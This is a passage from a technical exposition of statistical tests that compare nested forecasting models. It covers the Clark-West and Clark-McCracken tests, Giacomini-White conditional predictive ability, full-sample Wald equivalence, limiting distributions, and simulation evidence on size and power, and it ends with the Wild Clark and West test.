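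Training models on one loss function and evaluating them on another can reverse their ranking, even when the models are nested. Suppose a signal is positive half the time and negative the other half. After either signal, a price stays unchanged nine times in ten. Otherwise, it rises by 10 after a positive signal and falls by 10 after a negative one. The benchmark forecasts the mean price change, zero. The larger model forecasts 1 after a positive signal and −1 after a negative one, which minimizes squared error.

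| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 or −1, depending on the signal | 9.0 | 1.8 |

The signal is informative and both models use the coefficients that minimize squared error, yet the larger model is much worse by absolute error. Reducing its error in the tenth period introduces small errors in the nine quiet ones. A researcher who evaluates forecasts by absolute error or trading profits should train both models on that criterion or use a two-sided test.

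### Testing for population content

West's 1996 work on forecast tests uses forecasts to assess how accurate a model would be with its true coefficients. Clark and Michael McCracken developed this approach for nested models, and the Clark-West test follows it.

The main attraction of this hypothesis is that it does not depend on how much data the forecaster has. Whether dividends help predict returns is the same question with ten years of data as with fifty. A positive answer is also useful in practice, because estimation error shrinks as the sample grows and the predictor's contribution does not. For the Swiss franc, with 120 months of data, the estimated contribution of interest rates was 0.45 and the estimation error was 0.51. If the relationship is stable, doubling the window should cut the estimation error to about 0.26, and the interest-rate model should then beat the benchmark. Both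 estimates are imprecise, but a comparison of raw MSPEs alone would not have shown that a longer window might help.

The objection is that nobody can forecast with the true coefficients. The null is true whether a researcher adds one useless predictor or ten, but with 120 observations, one raises the expected squared error by a little under 1 percent and ten raise it by roughly 8 percent or more. Someone who must issue a forecast next month needs to know about this increase. Reporting the out-of-sample R-squared beside the Clark-West statistic helps, but it doesn't show whether the difference in accuracy is due to chance.

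### Testing accuracy at the sample size in use

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, address that problem by testing the null hypothesis that the two models, as estimated, are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period. Under this null, the added coefficients are nonzero but small enough that the accuracy gained from the predictors equals the accuracy lost by estimating their coefficients, or $Q = N$ in the earlier notation.

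For one added predictor, one-step forecasts, a rolling window and errors with constant variance $\sigma^2$, the break-even condition is approximately

$$\gamma^2\,\text{var}(\tilde Z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

In a simulation based on US inflation and the Chicago Fed's activity index, Clark and McCracken set $\sigma^2$ to 0.8, and the index had a variance of about 0.59. With $R = 100$, the formula gives a break-even coefficient of 0.117. If the true coefficient is smaller than this but not zero, estimating it adds more error to the forecast than the predictor removes. Under the recursive scheme the estimates improve as the sample grows, so the break-even value is lower, about 0.097 if $P$ is also 100.

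Large-sample theory normally assumes that the coefficients stay fixed as the sample grows. Estimation error then disappears in the limit, so the larger model forecasts better whenever $\gamma$ is not zero, however small it is. Clark and McCracken instead let the coefficient shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which keeps the added predictors' contribution in balance with the error from estimating their coefficients. They present this as a mathematical device, not as a description of real coefficients.

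They obtain critical values with a bootstrap, which repeats the forecasting exercise on artificial data. They first estimate the larger model with its added coefficients constrained to the break-even size. They then create artificial outcomes by adding randomly rescaled residuals to the model's fitted values, rerun both sets of forecasts and calculate the unadjusted t-statistic. After many repetitions, they reject the null at the 10 percent level if the actual statistic exceeds 90 percent of the artificial ones.

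The critical value determines which hypothesis the unadjusted statistic tests. The table gives rejection rates at the 10 percent level in the inflation simulation, with a rolling window and $R = P = 100$. The second coefficient is slightly above 0.117 because Clark and McCracken refined the approximation by simulation.

| True coefficient | Critical values for a zero coefficient | Critical values for equal finite-sample accuracy | Normal critical values |
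|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1245 | 28.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |

The 28.7 percent rejection rate is good if a researcher wants to detect whether the added predictor has predictive content in the population, because its coefficient isn't zero. But the rate is too high for a forecaster choosing a model, because the larger model is no more accurate than the benchmark.

Clark and McCracken keep the test one-sided, although the proof above no longer requires this, because with estimated coefficients the larger model can be less accurate as well as more accurate. They justify the choice by parsimony. A forecaster uses the simple model unless there is good evidence for the larger one, so evidence against the larger model would not change which model the forecaster uses.

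The bootstrap has theoretical support only for a single added predictor, or for one-step forecasts whose errors have constant variance. The theory does not cover several predictors combined with longer horizons or changing variances, although Clark and McCracken found only modest distortions in simulations. The method also applies only to linear models estimated by least squares, and its null hypothesis changes with the sample, so a predictor that fails with 100 observations may pass with 200.

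### Testing the forecasting method

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, go further and make estimation error a permanent part of the comparison. They compare forecasting methods, each of which includes the model, the way of estimating it and the window of data. Their 2003 working paper of the same title gives the reasoning in detail. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecise or change over time. Such changes are likely in economic data because statistical agencies revise their definitions and governments change the rules of trade. Discarding old observations is then sensible, but a forecaster who does so will always have some estimation error.

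Their large-sample theory therefore lets the number of forecasts grow while the estimation window stays at a fixed, finite length. The simplest version of their null is

$$E\left[e_1^2 - e_2^2\right] = 0,$$

where the errors come from the forecasts as issued. The test uses the Diebold-Mariano statistic with normal critical values. Under this theory the statistic's variance does not collapse when models are nested, because estimated coefficients keep the two forecasts apart. The approach also covers non-nested models and Bayesian or nonparametric methods. Giacomini and White used it to compare several ways of forecasting eight US economic series from a set of 146. Bayesian shrinkage did best for measures of real activity, while for price indexes none of the methods was distinguishable from an autoregression.

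The Giacomini-White null and the Clark-West null cannot both be true of the same nested comparison. If the predictors are worthless, as under the Clark-West null, estimation error makes the larger method forecast worse. The two methods are equally accurate, as under the Giacomini-White null, only if the predictors contribute enough to offset that error. Either method may be more accurate, so Giacomini and White use two-sided tests. In simulations with one added predictor and equal finite-sample accuracy, Clark and McCracken found that at the 10 percent level the two-sided version had a median rejection rate of 10 percent, compared with 7 percent for the one-sided version.

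Such a result applies only to the window length that produced it. A model estimated on 60 months of data might lose to an autoregression but win with 120 months. The theory also excludes the recursive scheme, in which estimation error fades as the sample grows. In the Estima thread on the Diebold-Mariano procedure, however, Todd Clark says that the test works slightly better in simulated data with recursive forecasts than with rolling ones.

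### The dispute over the conditional null

Giacomini and White's main proposal is a stronger hypothesis, that nobody can tell in advance which method will be more accurate:

$$E\left[e_{1,t+1}^2 - e_{2,t+1}^2 \mid \mathcal F_t\right] = 0 \quad \text{at every date } t,$$

where $\mathcal F_t$ is everything known at date $t$. A researcher tests this by checking whether something known beforehand, such as the state of the business cycle, predicts the difference in squared errors. A forecaster could use such a result to switch between methods.

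Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this null is almost never true. The difference in squared errors can be written as

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = (f_2-f_1)(2y-f_1-f_2).$$

Both forecasts are known at date $t$. If they differ, the expected difference in their squared errors is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. The forecasts include estimation errors, so for this to hold every period, the economy would have to respond to those errors.

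Zhu and Timmermann compare two nested models, a constant mean and a regression on one predictor. With a suitable coefficient, the two models' forecasts are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period, but the conditional null still fails. The unconditional null can therefore hold for nested models, as Clark and McCracken's break-even calculation also implies.

Under the conditional null, the standard error can ignore correlation between successive differences, and the simplest version of the Giacomini-White statistic does so. Zhu and Timmermann simulated two methods that were equally accurate on average, with strongly skewed outcomes, a window of 10 observations and 200 forecasts. The simple statistic rejected 17 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. An autocorrelation-consistent standard error lowered this only to 15 percent. A test that compared the average differences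 in the two halves of the evaluation period rejected 5 percent of the time.

Zhu and Timmermann also claim that the conditional null cannot hold when forecasters estimate coefficients over a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in a paper also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs an exception. One method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last $R$ observations, so the two are nested. He then assumes that each outcome's expected value is half that average, midway between the two forecasts. The null holds, but only if the forecaster's window matches the $R$ in the process that generates the outcomes. McCracken found no comparable example for regressions with other predictors.

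He regards such a process as very unlikely in economic data. If the conditional null held for inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan, expected inflation would always be the average of the two. Expected inflation could not also be the average of Morgan Stanley's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts unless J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always agreed. But all three could easily be equally accurate on average. A null that is nearly always false would do little harm if the test reliably rejected it. In McCracken's simulations with the wrong window, however, the t-test generally rejected well below 25 percent of the time unless there were 1,000 forecasts.

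McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, disputes the claim by Giacomini and White, and later by Diebold, that a test statistic for equal predictive ability is normally distributed in large samples. He gives a counterexample in which the statistic diverges with probability one even though the null is true. A fixed window alone therefore does not justify normal critical values. The criticism does not affect the question Giacomini and White raised, and researchers can still test the unconditional version with a more robust standard error or the split-sample test.

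### Testing on the full sample

If the null is $\gamma = 0$, a researcher can test it with a much older method, by estimating the larger model on all the data and using an F-test on the added coefficients. Diebold points out that the F-test is the most powerful test for nested linear models with normally distributed errors. In more general models, likelihood-ratio and Wald tests have a similar advantage in large samples. All of these tests use every observation, while an out-of-sample test uses the first $R$ observations only to estimate coefficients.

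Diebold answers the usual worry about overfitting by pointing out that full-sample methods can penalize extra predictors directly. The Akaike and Schwarz information criteria multiply the in-sample mean squared error by a factor that rises with the number of coefficients. With 300 observations, an extra predictor must reduce the in-sample error by about 0.7 percent to improve the Akaike criterion and about 1.9 percent to improve the Schwarz criterion. Diebold adds that splitting the sample can make data mining worse, because a researcher can also search for a favourable split date. Giacomini and White otherwise take a very different approach, but they agree that full-sample tests make better use of the data when the hypothesis is about population coefficients.

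Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show what the out-of-sample comparison does with the early data. They study the unadjusted statistic under the recursive scheme: the sum of the differences in squared errors, divided by the error variance. For one added predictor, one-step forecasts and errors of constant variance, it is approximately

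$$T \approx W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{first}} + \ln\frac{R}{R+P},$$

where $W_{\text{full}}$ and $W_{\text{first}}$ are Wald statistics (here, squared t-statistics) for $\gamma = 0$ in the full sample and in the first $R$ observations. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had a correlation of between 0.93 and 0.98.

Suppose $R = P$ and the predictor has a full-sample t-statistic of 3, so that $W_{\text{full}} = 9$. The out-of-sample statistic is about 7.3 if the first half of the data has a Wald statistic of 1, but only 0.3 if that Wald statistic is 8. When the coefficient is constant, this difference reflects only how the evidence happened to be split between the two halves, so subtracting the early evidence wastes information. The formula does not apply to the Clark-West statistic, which adds back the squared gap between the forecasts.

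But timing matters if a researcher suspects that the predictor has stopped working. Clark and McCracken think the best argument for out-of-sample tests is that they can detect changes in predictive ability that full-sample tests of a constant coefficient miss. They also concede that the literature has never fully explained why one would use out-of-sample methods. Diebold himself accepts them for studying how models performed in particular periods, provided the researcher uses the data as first published, not as later revised. He mentions work finding that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

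The Clark-West test is therefore hard to justify as the only test of a stable linear relationship. It is more useful alongside a full-sample test, as a check on whether the predictor's contribution continued in data not used for estimation.

### Matching the test to the question

| Practical question | Null hypothesis | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Do the added predictors contain information that shows up in later forecasts? | Added coefficients are zero | Clark-West, one-sided |
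| Do they contain information, assuming a stable relationship? | Added coefficients are zero | Full-sample F-test or Wald test |
| Is the larger linear model more accurate with this much data? | Equal accuracy as estimated | Clark and McCracken's bootstrap, one-sided by choice |
| Which of two methods forecasts better with this rolling window? | Equal expected loss | Giacomini-White unconditional test, two-sided |
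| Does anything known today predict which method will do better? | Equal expected loss given current information | Giacomini-White conditional test |
| Which of two surveys or other outside forecasts is more accurate? | Equal expected loss | Diebold-Mariano, two-sided |

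## What large-sample theory establishes

Most t-statistics can be compared with normal cut-offs such as 1.282 and 1.645 because, by a central limit theorem, an average of many observations divided by its standard error is approximately normal. The theorem applies only if the variance of the observations stays above zero as the sample grows. Comparisons of nested models violate this condition when the null hypothesis is true.

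### Why the variance collapses

In 1996 West proved a central limit theorem for forecasts made with estimated coefficients. In Clark and McCracken's account, the average of a measure of accuracy, such as the difference in squared errors, is approximately normal around its expected value at the true coefficients. The variance of this average has three parts: the variance if the coefficients were known, the variance due to estimating them, and the covariance between these two sources of error. The theorem requires the total variance to be positive, a requirement known as the rank condition.

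Under the null hypothesis, $u_1 = u_2$ at every date, so

$$u_1^2 - u_2^2 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2u_1(u_1-u_2) = 0 .$$

The first expression is the difference the Diebold-Mariano test uses, and the second is Clark and West's adjusted difference. Both are zero at every date, so they have no variance and the rank condition fails. *Go Wild for a While!* quotes West's rule of thumb that the condition probably fails whenever the quantity under comparison is identically zero at the true coefficients. The Clark-West adjustment corrects the average of the difference but not its variance.

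In real data the adjusted differences are not zero, because the estimated coefficients are not zero. As the sample grows, the estimates approach the true values, and the average adjusted difference and its standard error shrink towards zero at the same rate, so their ratio can still have a stable distribution. Clark and McCracken (1999) derived that distribution for one-step forecasts in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*.

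### The Clark-McCracken distribution

The simplest case shows where the distribution comes from. Suppose the outcome $u_t$ is unpredictable, the benchmark always forecasts zero, and the larger model has one useless predictor $z$ with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Under the recursive scheme, the estimated coefficient at date $t$ is approximately

$$\hat\gamma_t \approx \frac{S_t}{t}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{s \le t} z_{s-1}u_s .$$

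$S_t$ is a random walk, since each period adds a new, unpredictable step $z_{s-1}u_s$. The adjusted difference is twice the outcome times the larger model's forecast, so

$$c_{t+1} = 2u_{t+1}z_t\hat\gamma_t \approx 2\,\frac{S_t}{t}\,(S_{t+1}-S_t).$$

Each adjusted difference is therefore a new step multiplied by a weight that depends on all the earlier steps. The sum would be approximately normal if the weights were fixed, but each month's step also changes the weights in every later month.

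In large samples the random walk behaves like Brownian motion, its continuous-time counterpart, which Clark and McCracken write as $W(s)$. Time $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the data to 1 at the end, and the forecasts begin at $\lambda = R/(R+P)$. Under the recursive scheme, the limit of the Clark-West statistic is

$$\frac{\int_\lambda^1 s^{-1}\,W(s)'\,dW(s)}{\left[\int_\lambda^1 s^{-2}\,W(s)'W(s)\,ds\right]^{1/2}} .$$

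$W(s)/s$ plays the role of the estimated coefficients and $dW(s)$ that of the next step. $W$ has one component for each added predictor. If the errors have constant variance, that variance cancels, and so do the benchmark's coefficients and the number of predictors it contains. The distribution then depends only on the number of added predictors, the ratio of $P$ to $R$, and the estimation scheme. (Under the rolling scheme, the weights depend only on steps inside the current window.)

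The statistic's distribution is shifted to the left of the normal distribution. When the estimated coefficient keeps drifting away from zero, the statistic tends to be positive, but the larger model's forecasts also become more extreme, which raises the standard error. When the coefficient drifts back towards zero, the statistic tends to be negative and the standard error is smaller.

Under the fixed scheme, the statistic is normal in the limit for any ratio of $P$ to $R$. The researcher estimates the coefficient once, so later steps cannot affect the weight. The same is approximately true when $P$ is tiny compared with $R$ and the estimates barely change during the evaluation. Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, suggest that $P/R$ must be about 0.10 for this approximation to be reliable. At that ratio, five years of forecasts would require 50 earlier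 years of data.

For other cases, Clark and McCracken obtained critical values from 5,000 simulated draws of the limiting distribution. The table gives some of these values for the recursive scheme.

| $P/R$ | One added predictor, 90% quantile | One, 95% quantile | Four added predictors, 90% quantile | Four, 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.056 | 1.422 | 1.219 | 1.594 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 1.331 | 1.132 | 1.463 |
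| 5 | 0.922 | 1.336 | 1.090 | 1.445 |
| Normal distribution | 1.282 | 1.645 | 1.282 | 1.645 |

With one added predictor and $R = P$, the test has a true size of 10 percent if it rejects above 0.955. Rejecting above 1.282 instead gives a true size of between 5 and 6 percent. With four added predictors and $P/R = 0.1$, the 1.282 cutoff gives a true size of about 9 percent.

The choice of critical value can change a conclusion. In the stock-return example, Clark and West obtained a statistic of 1.17 under the recursive scheme, with 492 forecasts. This is significant at the 10 percent level by Clark and McCracken's critical value, but not by the normal one.

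The test statistic's distribution gets closer to normal as the number of added predictors grows. Each added predictor contributes its own random walk, and the numerator and the squared denominator are sums over these walks. With more walks, the numerator becomes more nearly normal and the denominator varies less relative to its size.

### The case for normal critical values

Clark and West recommend using normal critical values instead of looking up the correct value for each application. Normal values are simpler and, in the cases Clark and West checked, almost always err toward too few rejections.

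Their evidence is a set of tables that Clark and McCracken had compiled for 1 to 20 added predictors and 20 values of $P/R$ between 0.1 and 20. This gives 400 cases for the recursive scheme and another 400 for the rolling scheme. Clark and West checked whether

$$\text{90\% quantile} \;\le\; 1.282 \;\le\; \text{95\% quantile}.$$

Where this holds, a nominal 10 percent test has a true size between 5 and 10 percent in large samples. It held in all 400 recursive cases and in 396 of the rolling cases. In the four exceptions the 90 percent quantile was 1.29, so the test would reject only slightly too often. All four had at least 18 added predictors and a $P/R$ of 5 or 7.

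For the 5 percent test, the critical value 1.645 was never above the 99 percent quantile. It was below the 95 percent quantile in only 1 recursive case and 14 rolling cases, where that quantile was 1.65 or 1.66. The true size of a nominal 5 percent test is therefore between about 1 and 5 percent.

Clark and West stress that they have "no formal proof" of this pattern. They do not claim that it always holds, since other values of $P/R$ might produce exceptions and the simulated quantiles contain small errors. They consider a serious violation unlikely because the quantiles change little from one tabulated ratio to the next, which is a reasonable inference within the range of the tables. A bigger concern in practice is whether an application meets the conditions behind the tables: large $R$ and $P$, one-step forecasts, linear models estimated by least squares, and errors whose variance does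 not depend on the predictors. Clark and McCracken also exclude series with unit roots or time trends, although researchers can often use changes in such series instead.

### Changing variances and longer horizons

Financial returns have calm and volatile periods, and forecasts more than one period ahead have overlapping errors. Both features can change the limiting distribution. In their work on multi-step forecasts, Clark and McCracken show that it then also depends on a matrix $S$, which measures how strongly each random walk varies and how the walks move together. The limit becomes

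$$\frac{\int_\lambda^1 s^{-1}\,W(s)'S\,dW(s)}{\left[\int_\lambda^1 s^{-2}\,W(s)'S^2\,W(s)\,ds\right]^{1/2}} .$$

With one added predictor, $S$ is a single number that multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so it cancels. The tabulated quantiles, and the argument for 1.282 based on them, therefore still apply, provided that the researcher uses an autocorrelation-consistent standard error for longer horizons. Each added coefficient counts as one predictor. In an example on GDP growth, Clark and West add four quarterly lags of the Chicago Fed index, which count as four predictors.

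With two or more added predictors, $S$ generally remains. Suppose a researcher adds two predictors and the errors are far more volatile when the first one takes extreme values. The first coefficient is then much noisier, and its random walk dominates both integrals. If it dominates completely, the distribution is the same as with one added predictor, for which 1.282 is conservative. This suggests that unequal variances need not invalidate the normal cut-off, but the tables do not cover the cases in between.

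A researcher can estimate $S$ from the full sample and simulate the limit with that estimate instead of using the tables. The 90 percent quantile of the simulated values is the critical value for a 10 percent test. Clark and West use this method for recursive forecasts with several added predictors and either changing variances or longer horizons.

### Holding the estimation window fixed

In Giacomini and White's theory, the rolling window keeps a fixed length, so estimation error never disappears and the collapse doesn't occur. The theory gives an exact result when the benchmark always forecasts zero and the outcome is a martingale difference. Since the forecast $f_2$ is known in advance and the expected outcome is zero, the adjusted difference, $2yf_2$, has an expected value of exactly zero for any window length. Clark and West show in their 2004 draft that the statistic is then normal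 in the limit as $P$ grows, even with several predictors and a changing error variance, and that this also holds for the fixed scheme. The result is exact only in that limit, and in one of their simulated designs with changing variance, the approximation was still imperfect with 24,000 forecasts.

Clark and West do not extend the result to the recursive scheme. They write that the distribution seems to be non-normal even in very simple cases, such as the random-walk example above.

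For rolling forecasts, the distribution is thus normal under one theory but not the other, although both may describe the same data. The theories differ in which numbers are assumed to be large. If $P$ is ten times $R$, the evaluation contains ten non-overlapping windows, each with its own estimate, and the effects of individual estimates largely average out. If $P$ equals $R$, neighbouring windows share most of their data and there is much less averaging. Clark and West find that the fixed-window theory accounts well for their simulation results when $P/R$ is 2 or more.

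Most benchmarks have coefficients that must be estimated, and then the statistic is not centred exactly at zero. For example, if a benchmark forecasts stock returns with their estimated mean, unusually high returns in the estimation window make that mean too high, and the benchmark will tend to forecast too high. The same returns raised share prices and lowered the dividend-price ratio, which moves the larger model's forecast away from the benchmark's. The benchmark's error and the gap between the forecasts therefore have a common cause, and their product can have a nonzero average even if the ratio does not help forecast returns.

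With a fixed window, making more forecasts shrinks the standard error around this offset but does not remove the offset itself, so a large enough $P$ would make the statistic misleading. In practice the offset can be tiny. Clark and West simulated useless predictors with values chosen to resemble stock returns, using a rolling window of 120 months and 720 forecasts. The population MSPE was 18, the average raw difference in MSPE was −0.24, and the average adjusted difference was 0.01. On these figures, the offset is less than a tenth of the adjusted difference's standard error and would equal one standard error only with on the order of 100,000 forecasts.

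The fixed-window theory can also be used to construct a confidence interval for the expected adjusted difference at the window length in use. Because of the offset, an interval that excludes zero is not quite evidence that the added coefficients are nonzero.

### Cases outside the theory

Clark and McCracken's tables end at 20 added predictors, but a researcher who adds a count for each of several hundred words has far more. The limiting distribution approaches the normal as predictors are added, but only if the estimation sample is very large compared with the number of predictors. With 120 observations and 100 added predictors, the estimated coefficients are far from their true values, and with more predictors than observations, least squares has no unique solution. In *Inference about predictive ability when there are many predictors*, Anatolyev lets the number of predictors grow with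 the sample, though more slowly. He finds that average measures of forecast performance can then have a bias that is absent when predictors are few.

Some researchers condense a large set of series into a few common factors and use them as predictors. Clark and McCracken's theory treats the predictors as observed, but these factors are estimated. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* (2025) extends newer tests, designed to avoid the non-standard distribution, to estimated factors.

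The derivation does not extend directly to nonlinear learners. It relies on a least-squares coefficient being built from a running sum of predictors times errors, which becomes the random walk, and a neural network's forecast has no such simple form. Clark and McCracken also require the same loss function for estimating and evaluating the models. Lasso does not meet this condition, because its estimation adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared errors. Clark and McCracken leave nonlinear models to later research. Clark and West consider their statistic easy to compute for nonlinear models with a fixed set of parameters, but warn that some of their large-sample results may not carry over.

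Multi-step theory mostly covers direct forecasts, which use a separate regression for each horizon. In their main comparison of inflation models, Kwon and colleagues used iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month equation repeatedly. Suppose the true coefficient on last month's inflation is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.95. After twelve rounds, the weight on current inflation is $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54, when it should be $0.9^{12}$, or 0.28. Estimation error enters an iterated forecast through powers of the coefficient, while it enters a direct forecast linearly. Clark and McCracken did not extend their results to iterated forecasts. In simulations with these forecasts, *Go Wild for a While!* finds that the Clark-West test can reject a true null far too often at long horizons.

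## Simulations of size and power, and the proposed replacements

For one-step forecasts, large-sample theory predicts that a Clark-West test at the 10 percent level will reject a true null between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The theory doesn't establish how large the sample must be for this to hold, or how often the test detects a predictor that works. Economists study these questions by simulation. They specify an artificial economy in which they know whether the predictor matters, generate thousands of data sets from it and count how often the test rejects.

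### Two artificial economies

Clark and West built one economy to resemble monthly stock returns and another to resemble quarterly GDP growth. The stock-return economy has two equations:

$$y_t = 0.5 + \gamma z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad z_t = 0.15 + 0.95\,z_{t-1} + v_t .$$

Here $y_t$ stands for the return on the S&P 500 minus the interest rate, and $z_t$ for the dividend-price ratio. The benchmark forecasts a constant mean, and the larger model adds $z$. Returns are very noisy (the variance of $e_t$ is 18), and $z$ moves slowly. The shocks to $y$ and $z$ have a correlation of −0.75 because a jump in share prices raises the return and lowers the ratio. Clark and West set $\gamma$ to zero to measure size and to 0.35 to measure power.

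In the GDP economy, growth depends on its own previous value. The larger model adds four quarterly lags of an index modelled on the Chicago Fed's, but these lags affect growth only in the power experiments.

Clark and West generated 5,000 data sets for each setting. The monthly experiments use 120 or 240 observations for the first estimation and between 120 and 720 forecasts, and the quarterly ones use 80 or 120 observations and between 40 and 160 forecasts. Each combination is run with both rolling and recursive estimation, which makes 32 settings. Another 16 use the stock-return economy with a changing error variance. In half of these, calm and volatile periods alternate, and in the other half the variance depends on how far $z$ is from its mean.

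### How often the test rejects a useless predictor

The table gives the median size over all 48 settings.

| Method | 10% level | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted MSPE difference, normal critical values | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Clark-West, normal critical values | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Clark-West, critical values simulated from the limiting distribution | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Clark-West, bootstrap | 9.6% | 4.8% |
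| Chao, Corradi and Swanson's test | 10.7% | 5.5% |

For the bootstrap, Clark and West created 999 artificial samples from each data set, using estimated equations for the outcome and the predictor.

The unadjusted test gets worse as the number of forecasts grows. With a rolling window of 120 months, its size falls from 1.8 percent with 120 forecasts to practically zero with 720, because extra forecasts do not reduce the estimation error. A longer window does reduce it, and with 240 months and 120 forecasts the size is 3.5 percent.

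The adjusted test behaves much as the theory predicts. With 120 months for estimation and 720 forecasts, its size is 9.1 percent under the rolling scheme, where the fixed-window theory implies a roughly normal distribution. Under the recursive scheme, the size is 5.4 percent, in line with Clark and McCracken's tables.

Two of the 48 sizes, 11.1 and 10.7 percent, fall outside the range of 5 to 10 percent that Clark and West give for all of them. Both come from settings with 120 forecasts and an error variance that depends on the predictor. With 5,000 data sets, the simulation error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the true size in the first setting is probably above 10 percent. The excess is small, and with 720 forecasts the two sizes are 8.3 and 7.0 percent.

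### How often the test detects a useful one

Power in the stock-return economy is low. The table compares rejection rates at the 10 percent level under the recursive scheme, with 360 forecasts and 120 months of data in the first estimation.

| Method | Useless predictor | Useful predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted MSPE difference | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Clark-West, normal critical values | 6.2% | 19.0% |
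| Clark-West, simulated critical values | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| Clark-West, bootstrap | 9.8% | 27.0% |
| Chao, Corradi and Swanson's test | 10.7% | 6.1% |

Even with thirty years of monthly forecasts, the Clark-West test fails to detect the useful predictor about four times in five. The unadjusted test almost never detects it, and Chao, Corradi and Swanson's test rejects the null hypothesis less often when the predictor is useful than when it is not.

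Clark and West attribute the low power to the small amount of predictability in asset prices, and put the larger model's advantage in MSPE at about 5 percent. The coefficients they list imply a much smaller advantage. The variance of $z$ is $0.025/(1-0.95^2)$, or about 0.26, and multiplying it by $0.35^2$ gives a gain of 0.03, less than 0.2 percent of the error variance of 18. The smaller figure also fits the results better, because with a gain of 5 percent and 360 forecasts the test would reject almost every time. Estimating the coefficient from 120 months adds an error of about $18/120 = 0.15$, five times the gain, so the predictor has predictive content in the population but makes the forecasts worse.

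The power of 19 percent therefore reflects a very weak predictor, not a general property of the test. In the GDP economy, where the index matters much more, most of the power figures are above 80 percent. The Clark-West test detects the index at least 96 percent of the time in every setting, even with a rolling window of 80 quarters and only 40 forecasts, where the unadjusted test detects it 54 percent of the time.

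To separate the weakness of the unadjusted statistic itself from the effect of comparing it with the wrong distribution, Clark and West gave each statistic the critical value that makes its size exactly 10 percent. In the stock-return setting above, the unadjusted statistic then has a power of 23.4 percent and the adjusted one 26.8 percent, so most of the original difference was due to the critical value. A larger difference remains in the GDP economy with 80 quarters and 40 forecasts under the recursive scheme, where the unadjusted statistic has a power of 84 percent and the adjusted one 97 percent. Researchers cannot look up these corrected critical values and would have to simulate them for each application. The adjustment's main practical benefit is that it makes 1.282 a reasonable cut-off without any simulation.

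### Forecasts a year ahead

These results are for one-step forecasts. Clark and West put most of their results for longer horizons in an appendix they did not intend to publish, and those results are less reassuring. The table gives the size at the 10 percent level for forecasts twelve months ahead in the stock-return economy, with a rolling window of 120 months.

| Forecasts | Clark-West, normal | Clark-West, bootstrap |
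|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| 240 | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| 360 | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 720 | 11.8% | 10.6% |

With ten years of forecasts, the test rejects the null for a useless predictor almost twice as often as it should. It also rejects too often in the GDP economy when the forecasts are four quarters ahead. With a rolling window of 80 quarters, the size is 15.8 percent for 40 forecasts and falls to 10 percent only at 160.

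The standard error is the likely cause. Ten years contain only about ten separate twelve-month periods, too few to estimate the correlation between overlapping forecast errors reliably. If the estimate is too low, the standard error is too small and the t-statistic too large. Critical values simulated from the limiting distribution don't fix this, since they change only the cut-off. They are also usually lower than 1.282, so they add rejections, and with 120 forecasts the size rises to 24.7 percent. The bootstrap works better because it repeats the standard-error calculation on each artificial sample. For year-ahead forecasts over a decade or so, a statistic of 1.4 is weak evidence when judged against normal critical values.

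### What the artificial data leave out

In these experiments, Clark and West gave the bootstrap the correct form of both equations, including the number of lags, so that only the coefficients had to be estimated. They acknowledge that this probably overstates its accuracy in practice. A researcher with real data has to guess how the dividend-price ratio evolves, and a poor guess produces artificial samples that do not resemble the real sample.

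The simulations also gave the test favourable conditions. Both economies are linear with constant coefficients, and the benchmark always includes the right lags. Clark and West mention that Clark and McCracken sometimes found too many rejections when they used the data to choose the number of lags and the resulting benchmark was badly misspecified. This could happen with the news index if the autoregression leaves out a second lag of inflation that it needs. An index that merely reflects past inflation could then produce a significant statistic by adding information that the missing lag would also have provided.

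The experiments use at most four added predictors and at least 80 observations for estimation. The results are a poor guide to how the test performs on a regression with a hundred word counts as predictors, or on forecasts from lasso and neural networks, which need separate simulations.

### The Wild Clark and West test

Some econometricians have tried to replace the test with one whose statistic is exactly normal in large samples. This is difficult because the variance vanishes under the null. In *Go Wild for a While!*, Pincheira, Hardy and Muñoz solve this problem by deliberately adding noise.

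The Clark-West statistic uses the average of $e_1(e_1-e_2)$. The "Wild Clark and West" test replaces this with

$$w_t = e_{1,t}\,(e_{1,t}-\theta_t\, e_{2,t}),$$

where a computer draws each $\theta_t$ at random, independently of the data, from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a small variance $\phi^2$. Under the null, both errors equal $u_t$ at the true coefficients, so

$$w_t = u_t^2(1-\theta_t), \qquad E[w_t]=0, \qquad \text{var}(w_t)=\phi^2E[u_t^4] > 0 .$$

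Suppose the error in some month is 2. The original expression is $2(2-2)=0$, and it would be zero for an error of any size. The new expression is $2(2-2.1)=-0.2$ if the draw of $\theta$ is 1.05, and +0.2 if the draw is 0.95. These values average zero, but they vary, as West's 1996 theorem requires. Estimation error does not affect the limiting distribution, because small errors in the coefficients change the expected value of $w_t$ only through products of $u_t$ and the predictors, and these products average zero.

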